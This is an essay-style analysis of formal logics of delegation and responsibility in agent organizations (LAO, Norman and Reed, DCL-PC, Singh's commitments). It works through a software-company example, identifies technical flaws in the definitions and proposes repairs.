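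Transitivity allows Ines, the director, to skip Mara and put the programmer's role directly in charge of the module. Many companies would not accept this. Dignum and Dignum concede in a footnote that tasks often have to follow the chain of command, and explain that their relation describes only where the tasks end up. But their rule for delegation lets Ines assign the module to the programmer's role in one step, and it then never appears on the leader's list of objectives. If Jonas falls ill, nothing in the model connects Mara to the module.

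In the 2007 version of LAO, Dignum and Dignum define a dependency chain, which runs from a to b if a and b are the same agent, or if a has authority over someone from whom a chain runs to b. But authority in that version is already reflexive and transitive, so a chain exists exactly where authority does and the definition adds nothing. It would work better to limit authority to direct subordinates, let roles delegate only to them, and use chains to find out whom a task can eventually reach.

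Their worked example from 2007 does go down the chain one step at a time. Agent a has authority over b and c, and c has authority over d. The goal, for which a is responsible, is "(p and q) or r". Agent b can bring about p, d can bring about q, and a and c together can bring about r. First a makes b responsible for p and c responsible for q, and then c passes q on to d. By transitivity, a could have gone straight to d. (Dignum and Dignum add that without b the organization can never reach its goal, but this is a slip, since a and c can still bring about r.)

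An older form of the relation protects the chain of command in some cases. *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2005) attaches an objective to each dependency. The chair of a conference's program committee, for example, depends on the committee members for reviews of papers. Transitivity applies only where the objective stays the same. If the organizer depends on the chair for the program, and the chair depends on the members for reviews, the organizer gets no direct claim on any reviewer. But this wouldn't stop Ines from skipping Mara, because the objective is the same module at each step from director to leader to programmer.

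### What a leader can pass on

LAO's power of delegation is a rule that every model must satisfy:

if r ≤ q, role r is in charge of φ, and agent a holds r, then C_ar incharge(O, q, φ)

C_ar stands for what agent a is capable of when acting in role r. So if Mara holds the leader's role and that role is in charge of the module, she is capable of putting the programmer's role in charge of it.

Under the 2007 rule, authority alone was enough, so a boss could make a secretary responsible for anything, including coffee at home. The journal version is stricter about what the delegator may pass on but doesn't limit what the delegate may receive. For example, if the leader's role is also in charge of hiring, Mara can put the programmer's role in charge of hiring. The 2005 dependencies could rule this out because each specifies the objective it covers.

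The rule has a technical gap. LAO builds an agent's capabilities from basic facts about the domain, such as "the module is ready", and no combination of these logically guarantees that a role has something on its list. Read literally, the definition of capability therefore never makes Mara capable of putting anyone in charge. Treating "the programmer's role is in charge of the module" as a basic fact too would close the gap.

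With that repair, Mara can give the module to the programmer's role and also take it away, because whoever can make a basic fact true can also make it false. The rule guarantees her this power only while her own role is in charge of the module.

Dignum and Dignum also state the power of delegation as an axiom, which gives the capability to Mara as a plain agent instead of as leader. This doesn't follow from the rule, because a role can add capabilities that its holder otherwise lacks. It would also have an odd result, because an agent keeps the capabilities she has as a plain agent in every role she holds. If Mara were also a tester, she could assign the module in her role as tester.

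### Hierarchies, networks and teams

Dignum and Dignum use authority and lists of objectives to define several types of organization. They take the basic contrast between hierarchies and networks from the organization theorists Burns and Stalker.

| Type | Who is in charge of the desired facts | Who has authority over whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | a group of managers, each in charge of at least one | every other role is under some manager |
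| Flat hierarchy | a single manager | the manager has authority over every role, and no other role has authority over any |
| Network | every role is in charge of at least one, and none is left out | every role has authority over some role |
| Fully connected network | as in a network | every role has authority over every role |
| Team | as in a network | if r has authority over q, then q has authority over r |

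The software company is a hierarchy if the module is on the director's list. The leader has authority over the programmer, so the company isn't flat.

Several of these conditions go wrong because every role has authority over itself. In a flat hierarchy, only the manager's role may have authority over any role, but a programmer's role always has authority over itself, so no organization with subordinates can be a flat hierarchy. The condition on networks is too weak, because every role satisfies it through authority over itself. A set of unconnected roles therefore counts as a network as long as each has something to do. Dignum and Dignum explain this condition as a relation to some *other* agent, and adding "other" to both definitions would repair them.

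Another problem is that a fully connected network of two or more roles also counts as a hierarchy if one of its roles is in charge of all the desired facts. That role has authority over all the others, so it can be called the manager. To distinguish the two structures, the definition of a hierarchy would have to specify that subordinates have no authority over their managers.

Dignum and Dignum call structural dependency a partial order, which conflicts with their definition of a team. A partial order is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric, so two different roles can never have authority over each other, but in a team of two or more connected roles they do. Since Dignum and Dignum list only reflexivity and transitivity, the simplest correction is to require only a preorder, which has those two properties and may contain loops. In the 2005 report they said they wanted a partial order to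 avoid circular dependencies, but they also made the relation between members of a network symmetric. Their concern was justified, because roles in a circle of authority can pass a task around forever.

### Good and efficient organizations

An organization may have all the skills it needs and still be unable to get a task to the person who has them. Dignum and Dignum's definition of a good organization rules this out. Whenever the organization is capable of φ and a group of roles has the initiative for φ, that group must have authority over some roles whose holders are capable of φ. These may be the group's own roles, since every role has authority over itself.

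If Mara, the leader, can't program but Jonas, the programmer, can, the company is good with respect to the module because the leader has authority over the programmer. If the only person who can write the module works in a department that doesn't answer to Mara, the company can produce it but isn't good.

The definition inherits both flaws in LAO's account of group capability. In the repaired version used below, role holders pool their skills, and the facts they can change must actually bring about the result.

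Efficiency also constrains what role holders do. Suppose a role has the initiative for φ and none of its holders is capable of φ, but the organization knows that someone in a subordinate role is. In an efficient organization, a holder of the first role then sees to it that the subordinate role is in charge. In LAO, seeing to something means succeeding at the next step, so that holder can neither delay nor fail. Requiring only an attempt would be more reasonable.

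In another respect, the definition is too weak. It applies only where the organization knows who can do what, so an organization that knows nothing about its members' skills automatically counts as efficient. Dignum and Dignum write that the liberalized gas market in their example isn't efficient because it lacks this knowledge, but under the printed definition that lack makes it efficient. The definition needs a second condition, that if a subordinate is capable of the task, the organization knows it.

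The store of organizational knowledge would also have to allow statements such as "Jonas is capable of writing the module". As defined, it can hold only simple facts, their negations and combinations of these joined by "and".

### The Dutch gas market

Dignum and Dignum test their definitions on the Dutch gas market before and after liberalization:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | monopolist, trader, shipper, local transport manager | trader, shipper, local transport manager |
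| Authority | the monopolist over the other three | each of the three over the other two |
| In charge of providing gas | the monopolist | all three |
| In charge of one part | the trader buys gas, the shipper transports it, the local manager handles the local flow | the same |

Before liberalization, the market is good under the repaired definition because the monopolist has authority over three roles whose holders can together buy, transport and distribute gas, which amounts to providing it.

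If the monopolist's role disappears and nothing else changes, LAO doesn't imply that the organization must fail, although Dignum and Dignum say it can no longer achieve its objective. The trader is still in charge of buying gas, the shipper of transporting it and the local manager of the local flow. Each will eventually act on its own part, because LAO has a rule that a role in charge has the initiative. If their attempts succeed and the results hold at the same time, the customers get their gas. However, the organization is no longer well-defined, since no role has to have the initiative for the whole, and there is nobody to stop the trader from buying gas in March that the shipper is ready to move in June.

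The remedy that Dignum and Dignum describe is a fully connected network in which all three roles are in charge of providing gas. They then derive how the trader might organize the supply:

1. The trader's role is in charge of providing gas.
2. It therefore has the initiative for buying gas, transporting it and managing the local flow.
3. The trader is capable of putting the shipper in charge of transport and the local manager in charge of the local flow.
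4. The trader does both, all three attempt their parts, the attempts succeed and the market provides gas.

The second and third steps don't follow. A role can delegate only the tasks it is in charge of, and the trader is in charge of providing gas and buying it. The trader can put the shipper in charge of either, but not of transporting gas, which is the shipper's task and not the trader's. The monopolist had the same problem, since it could delegate the whole job but had no power to assign the parts. This went unnoticed because each role was already in charge of its part. That is still true in the network, so the shipper is already in charge of transport when the trader "delegates" it.

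LAO allows a task to be split up when it consists of several facts joined together. If Mara's role is in charge of the module and the manual, she can give the module to the programmer and the manual to a technical writer. Providing gas, however, is a single fact, and buying, transporting and distributing gas are the known means to it. LAO has no rule that puts a role in charge of the means to a goal because it is in charge of the goal.

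The 2005 report by Dignum and Dignum comes closer. It gives each objective a set of sub-objectives that together achieve it, and in a hierarchy a role may demand these from the roles below it. For a committee member who has to review a paper, the sub-objectives are to read it, write a report on it and send the report to the organizers. Dignum and Dignum also hold that the power to demand something includes the power to demand whatever follows from it. In the gas market, providing gas follows from the three parts, but the parts don't follow from providing gas, since a market might get its gas in some other way. The rule therefore doesn't give a role that can demand gas the power to demand the parts.

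A rule that would justify the trader's third step could read:

if r ≤ q, role r is in charge of φ, agent a holds r, and the organization knows that ψ₁, …, ψₙ together bring about φ, then a in role r is capable of putting q in charge of any of ψ₁, …, ψₙ

One could instead put all the means on role r's own list, but then LAO's rule of initiative would require someone to act on every one of them, even when the goal can be reached in several ways. In the 2007 example, the organization needs either both p and q or a third result alone, so pursuing all three would be wasteful. With a capability, the holder of the role can choose a plan and assign only the parts that plan needs. The definition of initiative would also have to change, so that dividing a task among several roles counts as acting on it.

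### Passing a task on forever

Dignum and Dignum claim that in a good organization, if a role has the initiative for a task, the organization will eventually attempt it. They write this as I_r φ → ◇H_O φ and say that it follows immediately from the definition of a good organization. They don't define what it means for an organization to attempt a task, but by analogy with their definition of an organization's capability, it should mean that some member or group of members attempts it.

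The claim doesn't follow from the definitions. It is weaker than the one Dignum and Dignum made in 2007, that a good organization eventually reaches every result for which someone is responsible. That earlier claim could not be right, since attempts can fail.

The idle leader who keeps putting her own role in charge is a counterexample, because the company can remain good while a capable programmer under her has nothing to do.

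Requiring that a holder pass the task to a *different* role excludes this case, but two roles can produce the same result between them. Suppose that Mara and Jonas work as a team, so that the leader's role and the programmer's role have authority over each other. Jonas can program. The company moves between two states:

- State A: the leader's role is in charge and the module is not ready. The only next state is B, and Mara, as leader, contributes to the step.
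- State B: the programmer's role is in charge and the module is not ready. The only next state is A, and Jonas, as programmer, contributes to the step.

(The model also needs a third state, unreachable from these two, in which neither role is in charge. LAO requires this before it counts anyone as capable of putting a role in charge.)

At A, Mara attempts to put the programmer's role in charge, because she has the power to do so and her only step leads there. Her role therefore has the initiative. The same holds for Jonas at B. The company is well-defined because some role always has the initiative for the module, and successful because Jonas is capable of writing it. It is also good, because each role has authority over both roles and so can always reach Jonas's skills. If nobody has recorded what Jonas can do, it also counts as efficient. Yet nobody ever attempts to write the module, and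 nobody is able to, because no step leads to a state where it is ready.

This is possible in the gas market after liberalization because all three roles are in charge of providing gas, and each can put either of the others in charge of it.

Goodness doesn't help because it concerns where a task *can* go. A route to a capable person may exist without anyone using it, and a capable person who receives the task may send it back.

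Handovers can also fail. Suppose Mara attempts to put the programmer's role in charge, but a fire alarm interrupts her, and in the next state neither role is in charge. Her attempt alone satisfies the definition of initiative, and LAO has no rule that keeps her role in charge after a failed handover. Even in the strictest hierarchy, the module can then disappear from every list, although no one attempted to bring that about.

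An extra condition with two parts restores the claim for any task that has a role in charge:

- Once some role is in charge of the task, at least one role is in charge of it at every later state until someone attempts it.
- On no path do role holders attempt to pass the task on infinitely often without anyone ever attempting the task itself.

The second part is the formula ∀(GF D → F T), where D means that someone attempts to put a role in charge of the task, and T means that someone attempts the task. The formula means that on every path where D happens infinitely often, T happens at some point.

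To see why the condition works, suppose that a role is in charge of the module but that on some path nobody ever attempts it. By the first part of the condition, some role is in charge at every state on that path. By LAO's rule, that role has the initiative, so its holder must eventually attempt either the module or to pass it on. Since nobody attempts the module, the holder must attempt to pass it on. Some role is still in charge after that handover, so the same reasoning applies. The handovers therefore never stop, which contradicts the second part. The argument does not depend on the assumption that the organization is good.

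A company could satisfy the second part by limiting how many times anyone may pass a task on. It could also rely on a strict hierarchy, provided that authority stays fixed, that it is the only source of the power to delegate, and that handovers always succeed. The task can then only move down, and whoever holds the lowest role has nobody to give it to and must attempt it.

### Agreements and dependence

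So far, authority has been part of the structure. If a designer writes "leader ≤ programmer", Mara can assign tasks to Jonas's role whether or not he agrees. This suits a hierarchy better than a market. Dignum and Dignum intend the liberalized gas companies to negotiate contracts with each other, but the formal rule lets each company put the others in charge without asking, which is an odd way to model negotiation.

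In the 2005 report Dignum and Dignum distinguish these cases by the way an organization coordinates its work. Take the program chair and the committee members again, with the chair depending on the members for reviews:

| Coordination | How a paper gets its reviewer |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | the chair demands a review from a member |
| Market | members ask for the papers they want |
| Network | either side can start, on terms that they may have agreed beforehand |

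They also list three reasons why an agent might accept a request. The first is power, which comes from the structure and stays largely the same whatever the agents do. The second is authorization, which the agents create by agreement, often for a limited time and under certain conditions. The third is charity, where the agent chooses to help. LAO keeps only a general relation that covers both requests and demands, and does not model how the two sides reach an agreement.

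The account of markets is not quite consistent. A bid in a market should leave the other side free to refuse, and in the prose the chair does decide whether to give a member the paper. But under the axioms, the member's request already obliges the chair to give it, so if two members ask for a paper that needs one reviewer, the chair is obliged to give it to both.

The word "dependency" can mislead here, because the chair depends on the members but, in a hierarchy, also has power over them. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues develop a logic of intention and action in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* to analyze several forms of power. On a view of power based on dependence, power belongs to the party that others depend on. If Jonas is the only person who can write the module, Mara needs him, which gives him power over her even though she is his boss. He could ask for a raise before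 he starts. Needing someone therefore doesn't entitle a leader to give orders, and if anything it weakens her position. The entitlement has to come from something else, such as a contract or the organization's rules.

### Power that comes from rules

Dignum and Dignum refer readers to Jones and Sergot for a fuller treatment of power, which Jones and Sergot locate in an institution's rules. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* summarizes their view that power is a "counts-as" relation, in which certain behavior by certain parties counts as something further within a given institution. Suppose the software company assigns work through an online task list. When Mara enters Jonas's name next to the module, this counts as putting his role in charge. If a visitor types the same name into the same field, it has no such effect, because the company's rules determine whose entries count.

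LAO treats the two kinds of capability alike. Mara's capability to write a manual and her capability to assign the module are both defined as the ability to change a fact. Separating them would solve some of the problems above. The company could rule that an assignment counts only if it comes from the direct superior, so the director could no longer skip the leader. It could also give one role the power to assign a task and another the power to withdraw it. This is impossible in LAO once assignments are basic facts, because any role with one of these powers then also has the other.

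Power of this kind is also distinct from permission. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* notes that computational systems generally treat the two as the same, so a user who isn't permitted to do something to the system also has no power to do it. Many office programs work this way, hiding the button for an action the user isn't permitted to take. Human organizations often separate the two. The company may forbid leaders to assign work on Sundays and still treat a Sunday assignment as valid. If Mara assigns Jonas a task on a Sunday, he has the task and she has broken a rule. LAO can't describe this case because it contains no norms for her to break. Lindahl's account, as the same paper describes it, is broader and treats a power as a possibility, which may be a permission, a practical possibility or a legal one.

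In logics that attach duties to roles, such as Carmo's, it is natural to model delegation as a transfer of obligations or permissions from one agent to another. Whether an agent can make the transfer then depends heavily on the roles in which the two agents act. As project leader, Mara can pass a duty to Jonas as programmer, but she can't do so as a fellow member of the chess club. The transfer can also be incomplete in ways that LAO doesn't capture, because delegation in LAO transfers only a place on a list. Jonas may need permission to read the customer's files, a license for a compiler and some of the project's budget. If Mara gives him the duty to write the module but keeps all of these herself, he can't do the task even though he has the skill.

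## Is the delegator still responsible after delegating?

Suppose Ines, the director, has told Mara to get the module written, and Mara has told Jonas to write it. Mara may now feel that the module is Jonas's problem, and Ines may disagree. Logicians have modelled delegation in several ways, which differ most when Jonas fails to deliver:

| What delegation does | What Mara keeps | If Jonas falls ill and the module never appears |
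|---|---|---|
| responsibility spreads up the chain | responsibility for whatever Jonas achieves at her command | nobody counts as responsible, but Jonas and Mara both have an unmet commitment |
| control passes to Jonas | nothing | only Jonas can give the control back |
| Jonas replaces Mara as the one who owes the module | nothing | only Jonas has an unmet commitment |
| Jonas owes the module and Mara stays liable | liability for the module | Ines can turn to Mara |
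| Mara merely counts on Jonas | the whole task | only Mara has failed |

### Acting through someone else

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) makes the most detailed case for the first view. Its logic has two operators. S_x A means that agent x is responsible for achieving a state A, such as "the module is ready". T_x α means that x is responsible for the execution of an action α, such as writing the module. Neither operator specifies how x fulfils the responsibility, so Mara can be responsible for the writing of the module without writing any of the code herself.

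Four of their assumptions about S matter here, and T obeys the same ones:

| Assumption | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | S_x A → A | if Jonas is responsible for the module's being ready, it is ready |
| Conjunction | S_x(A ∧ B) ↔ S_x A ∧ S_x B | being responsible for the module and the manual together is the same as being responsible for each |
| Consistency | S_x A → ¬S_x ¬A | nobody is responsible both for the module's being ready and for its not being ready |
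| Equivalence | if A and B are provably equivalent, so are S_x A and S_x B | the wording of the task makes no difference |

To these they add a legal principle, *qui facit per alium facit per se*: whoever acts through another acts himself. The logician Brian Chellas had already turned it into an axiom. Norman and Reed use one version for states and one for actions:

S_x S_y A → S_x A

S_x T_y α → T_x α

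In the example, if Mara is responsible for Jonas being responsible for the module, then she is responsible for the module too. By the success assumption, so is Jonas. Delegation therefore adds a responsible person without relieving the delegator of responsibility.

Norman and Reed present the first formula as an axiom, but it already follows from the assumptions in the table. "Jonas is responsible for the module's being ready" implies that the module is ready, so it is equivalent to "Jonas is responsible for the module's being ready, and the module is ready". If Mara is responsible for the first statement's being true, she is also responsible for the second's being true, and therefore for each part of it, including the module's being ready. A company that wanted an exception, say for work by outside contractors, would therefore have to give up one of the other assumptions as well. The second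 formula does not follow in this way, because it connects two different operators.

The principle has no use in some other logics of action. In Belnap and Perloff's logic, agents choose independently, and every combination of their choices must be possible. If Mara's choice guaranteed that Jonas sees to the module, it could not be combined with his refusal. Chellas showed that in that logic no agent can therefore see to it that another agent sees to something. Norman and Reed conclude that Belnap and Perloff cannot accept the principle. Strictly speaking, it would hold in that logic, but only because its first part is never true.

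### From the command to the director's responsibility

In Norman and Reed's account, delegation usually happens through a command. They take their analysis of commands from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin, who held that a command requires more of its recipient than that it comes true. Jonas *wholeheartedly satisfies* Mara's command if, at every moment after she gives it, he has a plan for fulfilling it and follows that plan. If he forgets about the module and a colleague happens to write it, the command comes true, but Jonas has not wholeheartedly satisfied it.

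Norman and Reed then add a rule: if y wholeheartedly satisfies x's command to ensure α, then S_x T_y α. With this rule, responsibility travels up the chain from Jonas to Ines:

1. Ines commands Mara to ensure that the module gets written, which gives Mara a commitment to Ines.
2. Mara gives Jonas the same command, which gives Jonas a commitment to Mara.
3. Jonas writes the module. This normally makes him responsible for writing it, though Norman and Reed allow exceptions such as diminished responsibility in law.
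4. He has wholeheartedly satisfied Mara's command, so Mara is responsible for his being responsible.
5. By the legal principle, Mara is responsible for the writing of the module.
6. Mara has now satisfied Ines's command, so the same two steps make Ines responsible as well.

The sixth step needs more than Norman and Reed provide. Under their formal definition, a plan counts only if the command comes true in every possible world in which the agent carries out the plan. "Tell Jonas and wait" fails this test because Jonas might ignore Mara. "Tell Jonas, check on Friday, and write the module myself if he hasn't" passes, provided that she can reliably write it in the time left. The definition therefore requires a delegator to have a fallback, but Norman and Reed treat passing on the command as sufficient. If Mara cannot program and has no substitute, she cannot wholeheartedly satisfy Ines's command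 through Jonas, even if he delivers on time. A definition that required only a reasonable plan would avoid this problem, but it would have to specify what makes a plan reasonable.

### Responsibility for a result and for a risk

Delegated work usually lies in the future, so Norman and Reed add an operator F for "at some point in a possible future". They consider two ways of extending the legal principle:

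| Axiom | Formula | What it implies about x |
|---|---|---|
| weaker | S_x F S_y A → S_x F A | x is responsible for its being possible that A will come about |
| stronger | S_x F S_y A → F S_x A | in some possible future, x is responsible for A itself |

They test both on an example in which a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family. Suppose that the murder could happen if and only if the patient could be at home. Then the consultant is responsible for the possibility that the patient is at home, and therefore for the possibility that the patient is responsible for the murder.

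Under the weaker axiom, the consultant is responsible for making the murder possible. This might support a charge of negligence, depending on what the consultant knew. Under the stronger axiom, there is a possible future in which the consultant is responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think a court would be unlikely to find the consultant guilty of murder or manslaughter, so they advise against the stronger axiom for most social systems. (The weaker one, like the legal principle for states, already follows from their other assumptions.)

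Something similar could happen in the software company. Mara gives Jonas access to the customer's database so that he can test the module, and he deletes the data. She seems responsible for giving him access, but not for the deletion.

For the module itself, however, the weaker axiom is not enough for Ines. It makes Mara responsible only for the possibility of a finished module, and she could meet that responsibility even if the module were never finished. Under the rule about commands, Mara is also responsible for the writing itself once Jonas has written the module, because she told him to write it. She never told him to delete anything, so the rule does not apply to the deletion.

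### Orders with conditions and orders to groups

Sometimes a delegator wants one particular person to do the work. Norman and Reed imagine someone who delegates a report to the best writer on the team and does not want that writer to pass it on. They cannot simply forbid the act of delegating, because their logic has no such act: people delegate by commanding, asking, hinting and in many other ways. Instead they add a clause to the order. Mara tells Jonas to ensure that the module gets written and not to be responsible for anyone else's being responsible for it:

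T_Jonas *write* ∧ ¬S_Jonas T_z *write*, for every other agent z

If Ines happens to have separately asked an intern to write the module, Jonas has not violated the clause, because he did not bring about the intern's responsibility.

But the clause also has a loophole. Since S and T both imply success, Jonas is responsible for the intern's being responsible only if the intern writes the module. If Jonas secretly passes the work to the intern and the intern fails, the clause remains true. Mara can complain that she has no module, but she cannot say in this logic that Jonas broke the rule against passing the work on. To close the loophole, the clause would have to forbid giving anyone else a commitment to write the module, since a commitment can exist even if the module is never written.

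Ines can also give the opposite instruction and order Mara to have someone else write the module, as a dissatisfied customer might tell a builder to get another person to do the plastering.

Norman and Reed examine orders to groups in more detail. "All of you, submit your timesheets" addresses each member, while "someone shut the door" requires only one of them to act. They first try the obvious translations and reject both:

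- For the timesheets, each member is responsible for their own part. But if Jonas forgets his, Mara bears no responsibility for that, so the members do not act as a team.
- For the door, Mara is responsible or Jonas is. But if neither shuts it, this formula gives neither of them a personal share in the failure.

Norman and Reed therefore put another S in front. In the first case, every member is responsible for every member being responsible. In the second, every member is responsible for at least one member being responsible, so Mara and Jonas each have to take account of what the other is doing. Norman and Reed also generalize this to teams with a minimum size. If at least two of Ines, Mara and Jonas must attend a meeting and Jonas falls ill, Ines and Mara can work out that they both have to go.

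For states, the improved formula for an order to "at least one of you" is too strong, because it implies the simple formula for an order to each of you. Suppose Ines orders Mara and Jonas to make sure that at least one of them gets the module ready. Mara is then responsible for the statement "Mara is responsible for the module, or Jonas is". Either half of that statement implies that the module is ready, so by the same reasoning as before, Mara is responsible for the module being ready, and so is Jonas. This does not happen with actions, because being responsible for "Mara or Jonas ensures the writing" does not make Mara responsible for the writing.

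### Responsibility that vanishes with failure

A more basic problem is that the success assumption leaves no one responsible when the task isn't done. If Jonas falls ill and the module is not ready, S_Jonas *ready* is false, because it would imply that the module is ready. Jonas is therefore not responsible for the module being ready, and for the same reason neither is Mara or Ines. Norman and Reed show that the delegator shares responsibility for everything the delegate achieves, but people usually ask who is responsible when the delegate fails.

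Their own discussion sometimes relies on another sense of the word. In one example, a plane crashes after its control system fails, and an inquiry concludes that the manufacturers did not fulfill their responsibility to provide a safe aircraft. S cannot express unfulfilled responsibilities like this one.

The failure does appear in the commitments that the commands created. Jonas has an unmet commitment to Mara, and Mara has one to Ines. No rule cancels Mara's commitment when she commands Jonas, so we can reasonably conclude that she still owes the module. But Norman and Reed borrow their notation for commitments and remark that any suitable language would do. They give no rules for how long a commitment lasts or how passing on a task affects it.

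One remedy would be to put the obligation operator O in front of S, since O S_Mara *ready* can be true even if the module never appears. The logic would then need a separate rule stating whether Mara still has this obligation after she gives Jonas the order. The legal principle does not provide that rule, since it only describes what follows when Jonas succeeds.

### Giving control away

Van der Hoek and colleagues model delegation as a transfer of control. Their logic, DCL-PC, adds such transfers to CL-PC, in which exactly one agent controls each fact. In a transfer, written i ⇝_p j, agent i gives control of fact p to agent j. Agent i can do this only if it controls p at the time, and the transfer does not change whether p is true.

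Suppose Mara controls whether the module is ready, and she gives this control to Jonas. The module is still unfinished, but now only Jonas can make it ready. If he falls ill, Mara cannot take control back, because only the agent who has it can transfer it. No group without Jonas can finish the module until he returns control.

However, Mara and Jonas can still bring about together whatever they could before the transfer. A group can make a simple combination of facts true if and only if its members could transfer control of all their facts to one member, who could then make it true alone.

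DCL-PC is good at describing what a delegate needs for a task. Transfers can form programs with sequences, choices, tests and loops. For example, Mara can hand over a server, a license and a budget one at a time until Jonas can deliver. The additional operators do not increase the logic's worst-case complexity, since van der Hoek and colleagues show that deciding whether a formula can be true remains PSPACE-complete, as in CL-PC.

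Van der Hoek and colleagues also distinguish two levels of control. Mara has first-order control over the module if she can finish it or leave it unfinished, and second-order control if she can determine who has first-order control. In DCL-PC the two always go together, so she loses both when she hands over the module. A realistic leader would often give up only first-order control, so that she could reassign the module when Jonas falls ill. DCL-PC also can't forbid further delegation, because anyone who can set a fact can also give that power away. They acknowledge that we may empower someone to choose for us without wanting them to pass that power on, and they propose separating the two levels as an extension.

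Critics object that this is not really a theory of delegation. Norman and Reed say it does not cover responsibility, groups or tasks that leave the means unspecified, and Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, deny that delegation can be reduced to empowerment. The objection about responsibility matters most here. DCL-PC shows that Mara can no longer finish the module, but she may still owe it to Ines, since giving away the means to keep a promise does not usually release someone from it.

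### Debtors and creditors

Commitments let us describe what Mara owes separately from what she can do. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that the debtor x is committed to the creditor y, within a group G, to bring about p. The group supplies the norms and settles disputes. If Mara owes Ines the module, the commitment is C(Mara, Ines, *company*, *ready*).

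Singh lists six operations. An agent can create, discharge or cancel a commitment, and the creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. The last two operations change one of the parties:

| Operation | What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | the debtor | Jonas takes over the module from Mara | C(Jonas, Ines, *company*, *ready*) |
| Assign | the creditor | Ines transfers her claim to another director, Olga | C(Mara, Olga, *company*, *ready*) |

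In Singh's account, Jonas owes the module directly to Ines, and Mara is no longer involved. If Jonas does nothing, Ines has a claim against him. In Norman and Reed's account, Jonas owes the module to Mara, who owes it to Ines. If Jonas does nothing, Ines has a claim against Mara, and Mara has one against Jonas.

The 1999 definition also allows only the new debtor or the group to delegate, so Mara cannot get rid of the module simply by naming Jonas. He has to take it on, or the company has to give it to him. Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, lets the old debtor delegate.

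Most commitments are conditional, such as a commitment to deliver the module if the customer supplies a specification. According to the essay, the commitment is in force once the condition holds, and a debtor who then fails to fulfill it has violated it. If delegation replaces the debtor outright, Mara could hand the module to Jonas, who cannot program, and only he would violate the commitment when the module isn't delivered. That would give her little reason to choose her delegates carefully.

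Singh's course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019) avoid this result. Delegation still replaces the debtor, but the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible". The slides do not define this phrase, but a natural interpretation is a second, conditional commitment: if Jonas violates his commitment to deliver the module, Mara becomes committed to delivering it. Singh's framework allows this because a commitment can refer to other commitments.

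Contract law treats the two operations in much the same way. According to RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a textbook chapter, people who assign a right normally have no further obligation under it, while people who delegate a duty remain liable. The creditor can often demand performance from the new party as well, and can agree to release the original debtor from liability. Requiring the creditor's consent for this release is sensible because a change of debtor can hurt the creditor. It protects the software company's customer, for example, if the company hands the module to an unreliable subcontractor that the customer didn't choose.

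Agents cannot transfer some duties. Singh defines an "ought" as a commitment to the group as a whole that the debtor cannot cancel, and holds that nobody can delegate or assign it. A programmer's duty to the company to keep customers' data confidential might be an example. Some accounts of organizations apply a similar rule to the responsibility that comes with a role's tasks.

### What the delegate has agreed to

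So far Jonas has known about his task. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone define delegation more broadly and distinguish three degrees. In weak delegation, Mara builds her plan on something Jonas is going to do anyway, and he may not know that she is relying on it. In mild delegation, she induces him to do it without asking him. In strong delegation, she asks or orders him to do it, and he takes on the task.

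If Jonas is writing a similar module as a hobby and Mara plans to use it, he can stop at any time without letting anyone down. Mara is still responsible for the whole task, and if the module never appears, only she has failed. The same applies if she nudged him into starting. Responsibility can plausibly transfer only in strong delegation, and even then it depends on what the two of them agreed.

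Longin and Nguyen call the first case reliance and do not count it as delegation. They treat delegation as an act of communication in which Mara must intend to let Jonas know that she is relying on him to act. They criticize Falcone and Castelfranchi for leaving this implicit. The distinction is useful, even though the dispute is partly about the word "delegation", because Jonas cannot reasonably owe Mara a task he has never heard of.

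Delegation can take two forms. In delegation by request, the delegate may refuse and receives a new permission. For example, a car owner who asks a mechanic for a repair permits the mechanic to work on the car. In delegation by order, the delegate may not refuse and receives a new obligation, as when a company's president sends an employee to a meeting with journalists. The delegator must have the power to create the permission or obligation.

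Both definitions require the permission or obligation to be new, which doesn't suit an office well. Programmers usually have permission to write code before anyone asks them to, so Mara's polite request to Jonas would not count as delegation. Her order would not count either if he already had to write the module. The definitions also cover only what changes for Jonas, not whether Mara keeps a duty she already had.

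Mara's responsibility also depends on whether she delegates an action or a goal. Norman and Reed report that Castelfranchi and Falcone always include both in a delegated task, while Norman and Reed's own logic allows either one alone. Suppose Mara tells Jonas to translate the old module into another programming language because she expects this to make it faster. He translates it correctly, but it is just as slow. If she delegated only the translation, he has done what she asked, and the module's speed is still her concern. If she delegated the goal of a faster module, he has failed. Norman and Reed deliberately leave the connection between actions and their effects to a separate theory of causes, so in their logic being responsible for the translation does not make anyone responsible for the speed.

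### Two ways to complete LAO

LAO has no rule that determines whether the delegator stays in charge. When Mara puts the programmer's role in charge of the module, the module appears on that role's list of objectives, but it may or may not stay on the leader's list. Dignum and Dignum's wording fits both options. They write that an agent "hands responsibility" to a capable subordinate, and that a project leader should "take back" the task if the programmer fails, which suggests the leader no longer has it. But they also describe the subordinate as working "under the responsibility" of the supervising roles.

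Suppose first that the module leaves the leader's list at state 2 of the earlier tree, when the programmer's role receives it. Jonas attempts to write it, so his role has taken the initiative that LAO requires, and then he falls ill. If he never recovers and nobody else holds his role, the role cannot still be in charge at state 4, because it has no holder who will act. The module is then on nobody's list, and the company can end up in state 6, where nobody ever does anything about it. Mara has also lost her guaranteed power to reassign the module. The earlier condition against losing tasks does not help, because it keeps a task on some list only until someone attempts it, and Jonas already has.

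If the module stays on the leader's list until it is ready, State 6 becomes impossible, because the leader's role would still be in charge there and Mara would have to act. If her first substitute also fails, she has to act again. The company gets a form of supervision without a separate rule for it, and the task is no longer lost when a fire alarm interrupts a handover.

This option has an odd consequence under LAO's present definition of initiative. Mara must act on *every* path, including the one on which Jonas finishes the module the next day. She would then have to work on a finished module or assign it again. It would be better to count the task's completion as enough:

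◇(φ ∨ H_ar φ ∨ H_ar incharge(O, q, φ))

With this change, Mara can leave Jonas alone while he works and has to act only if the module would otherwise never appear.

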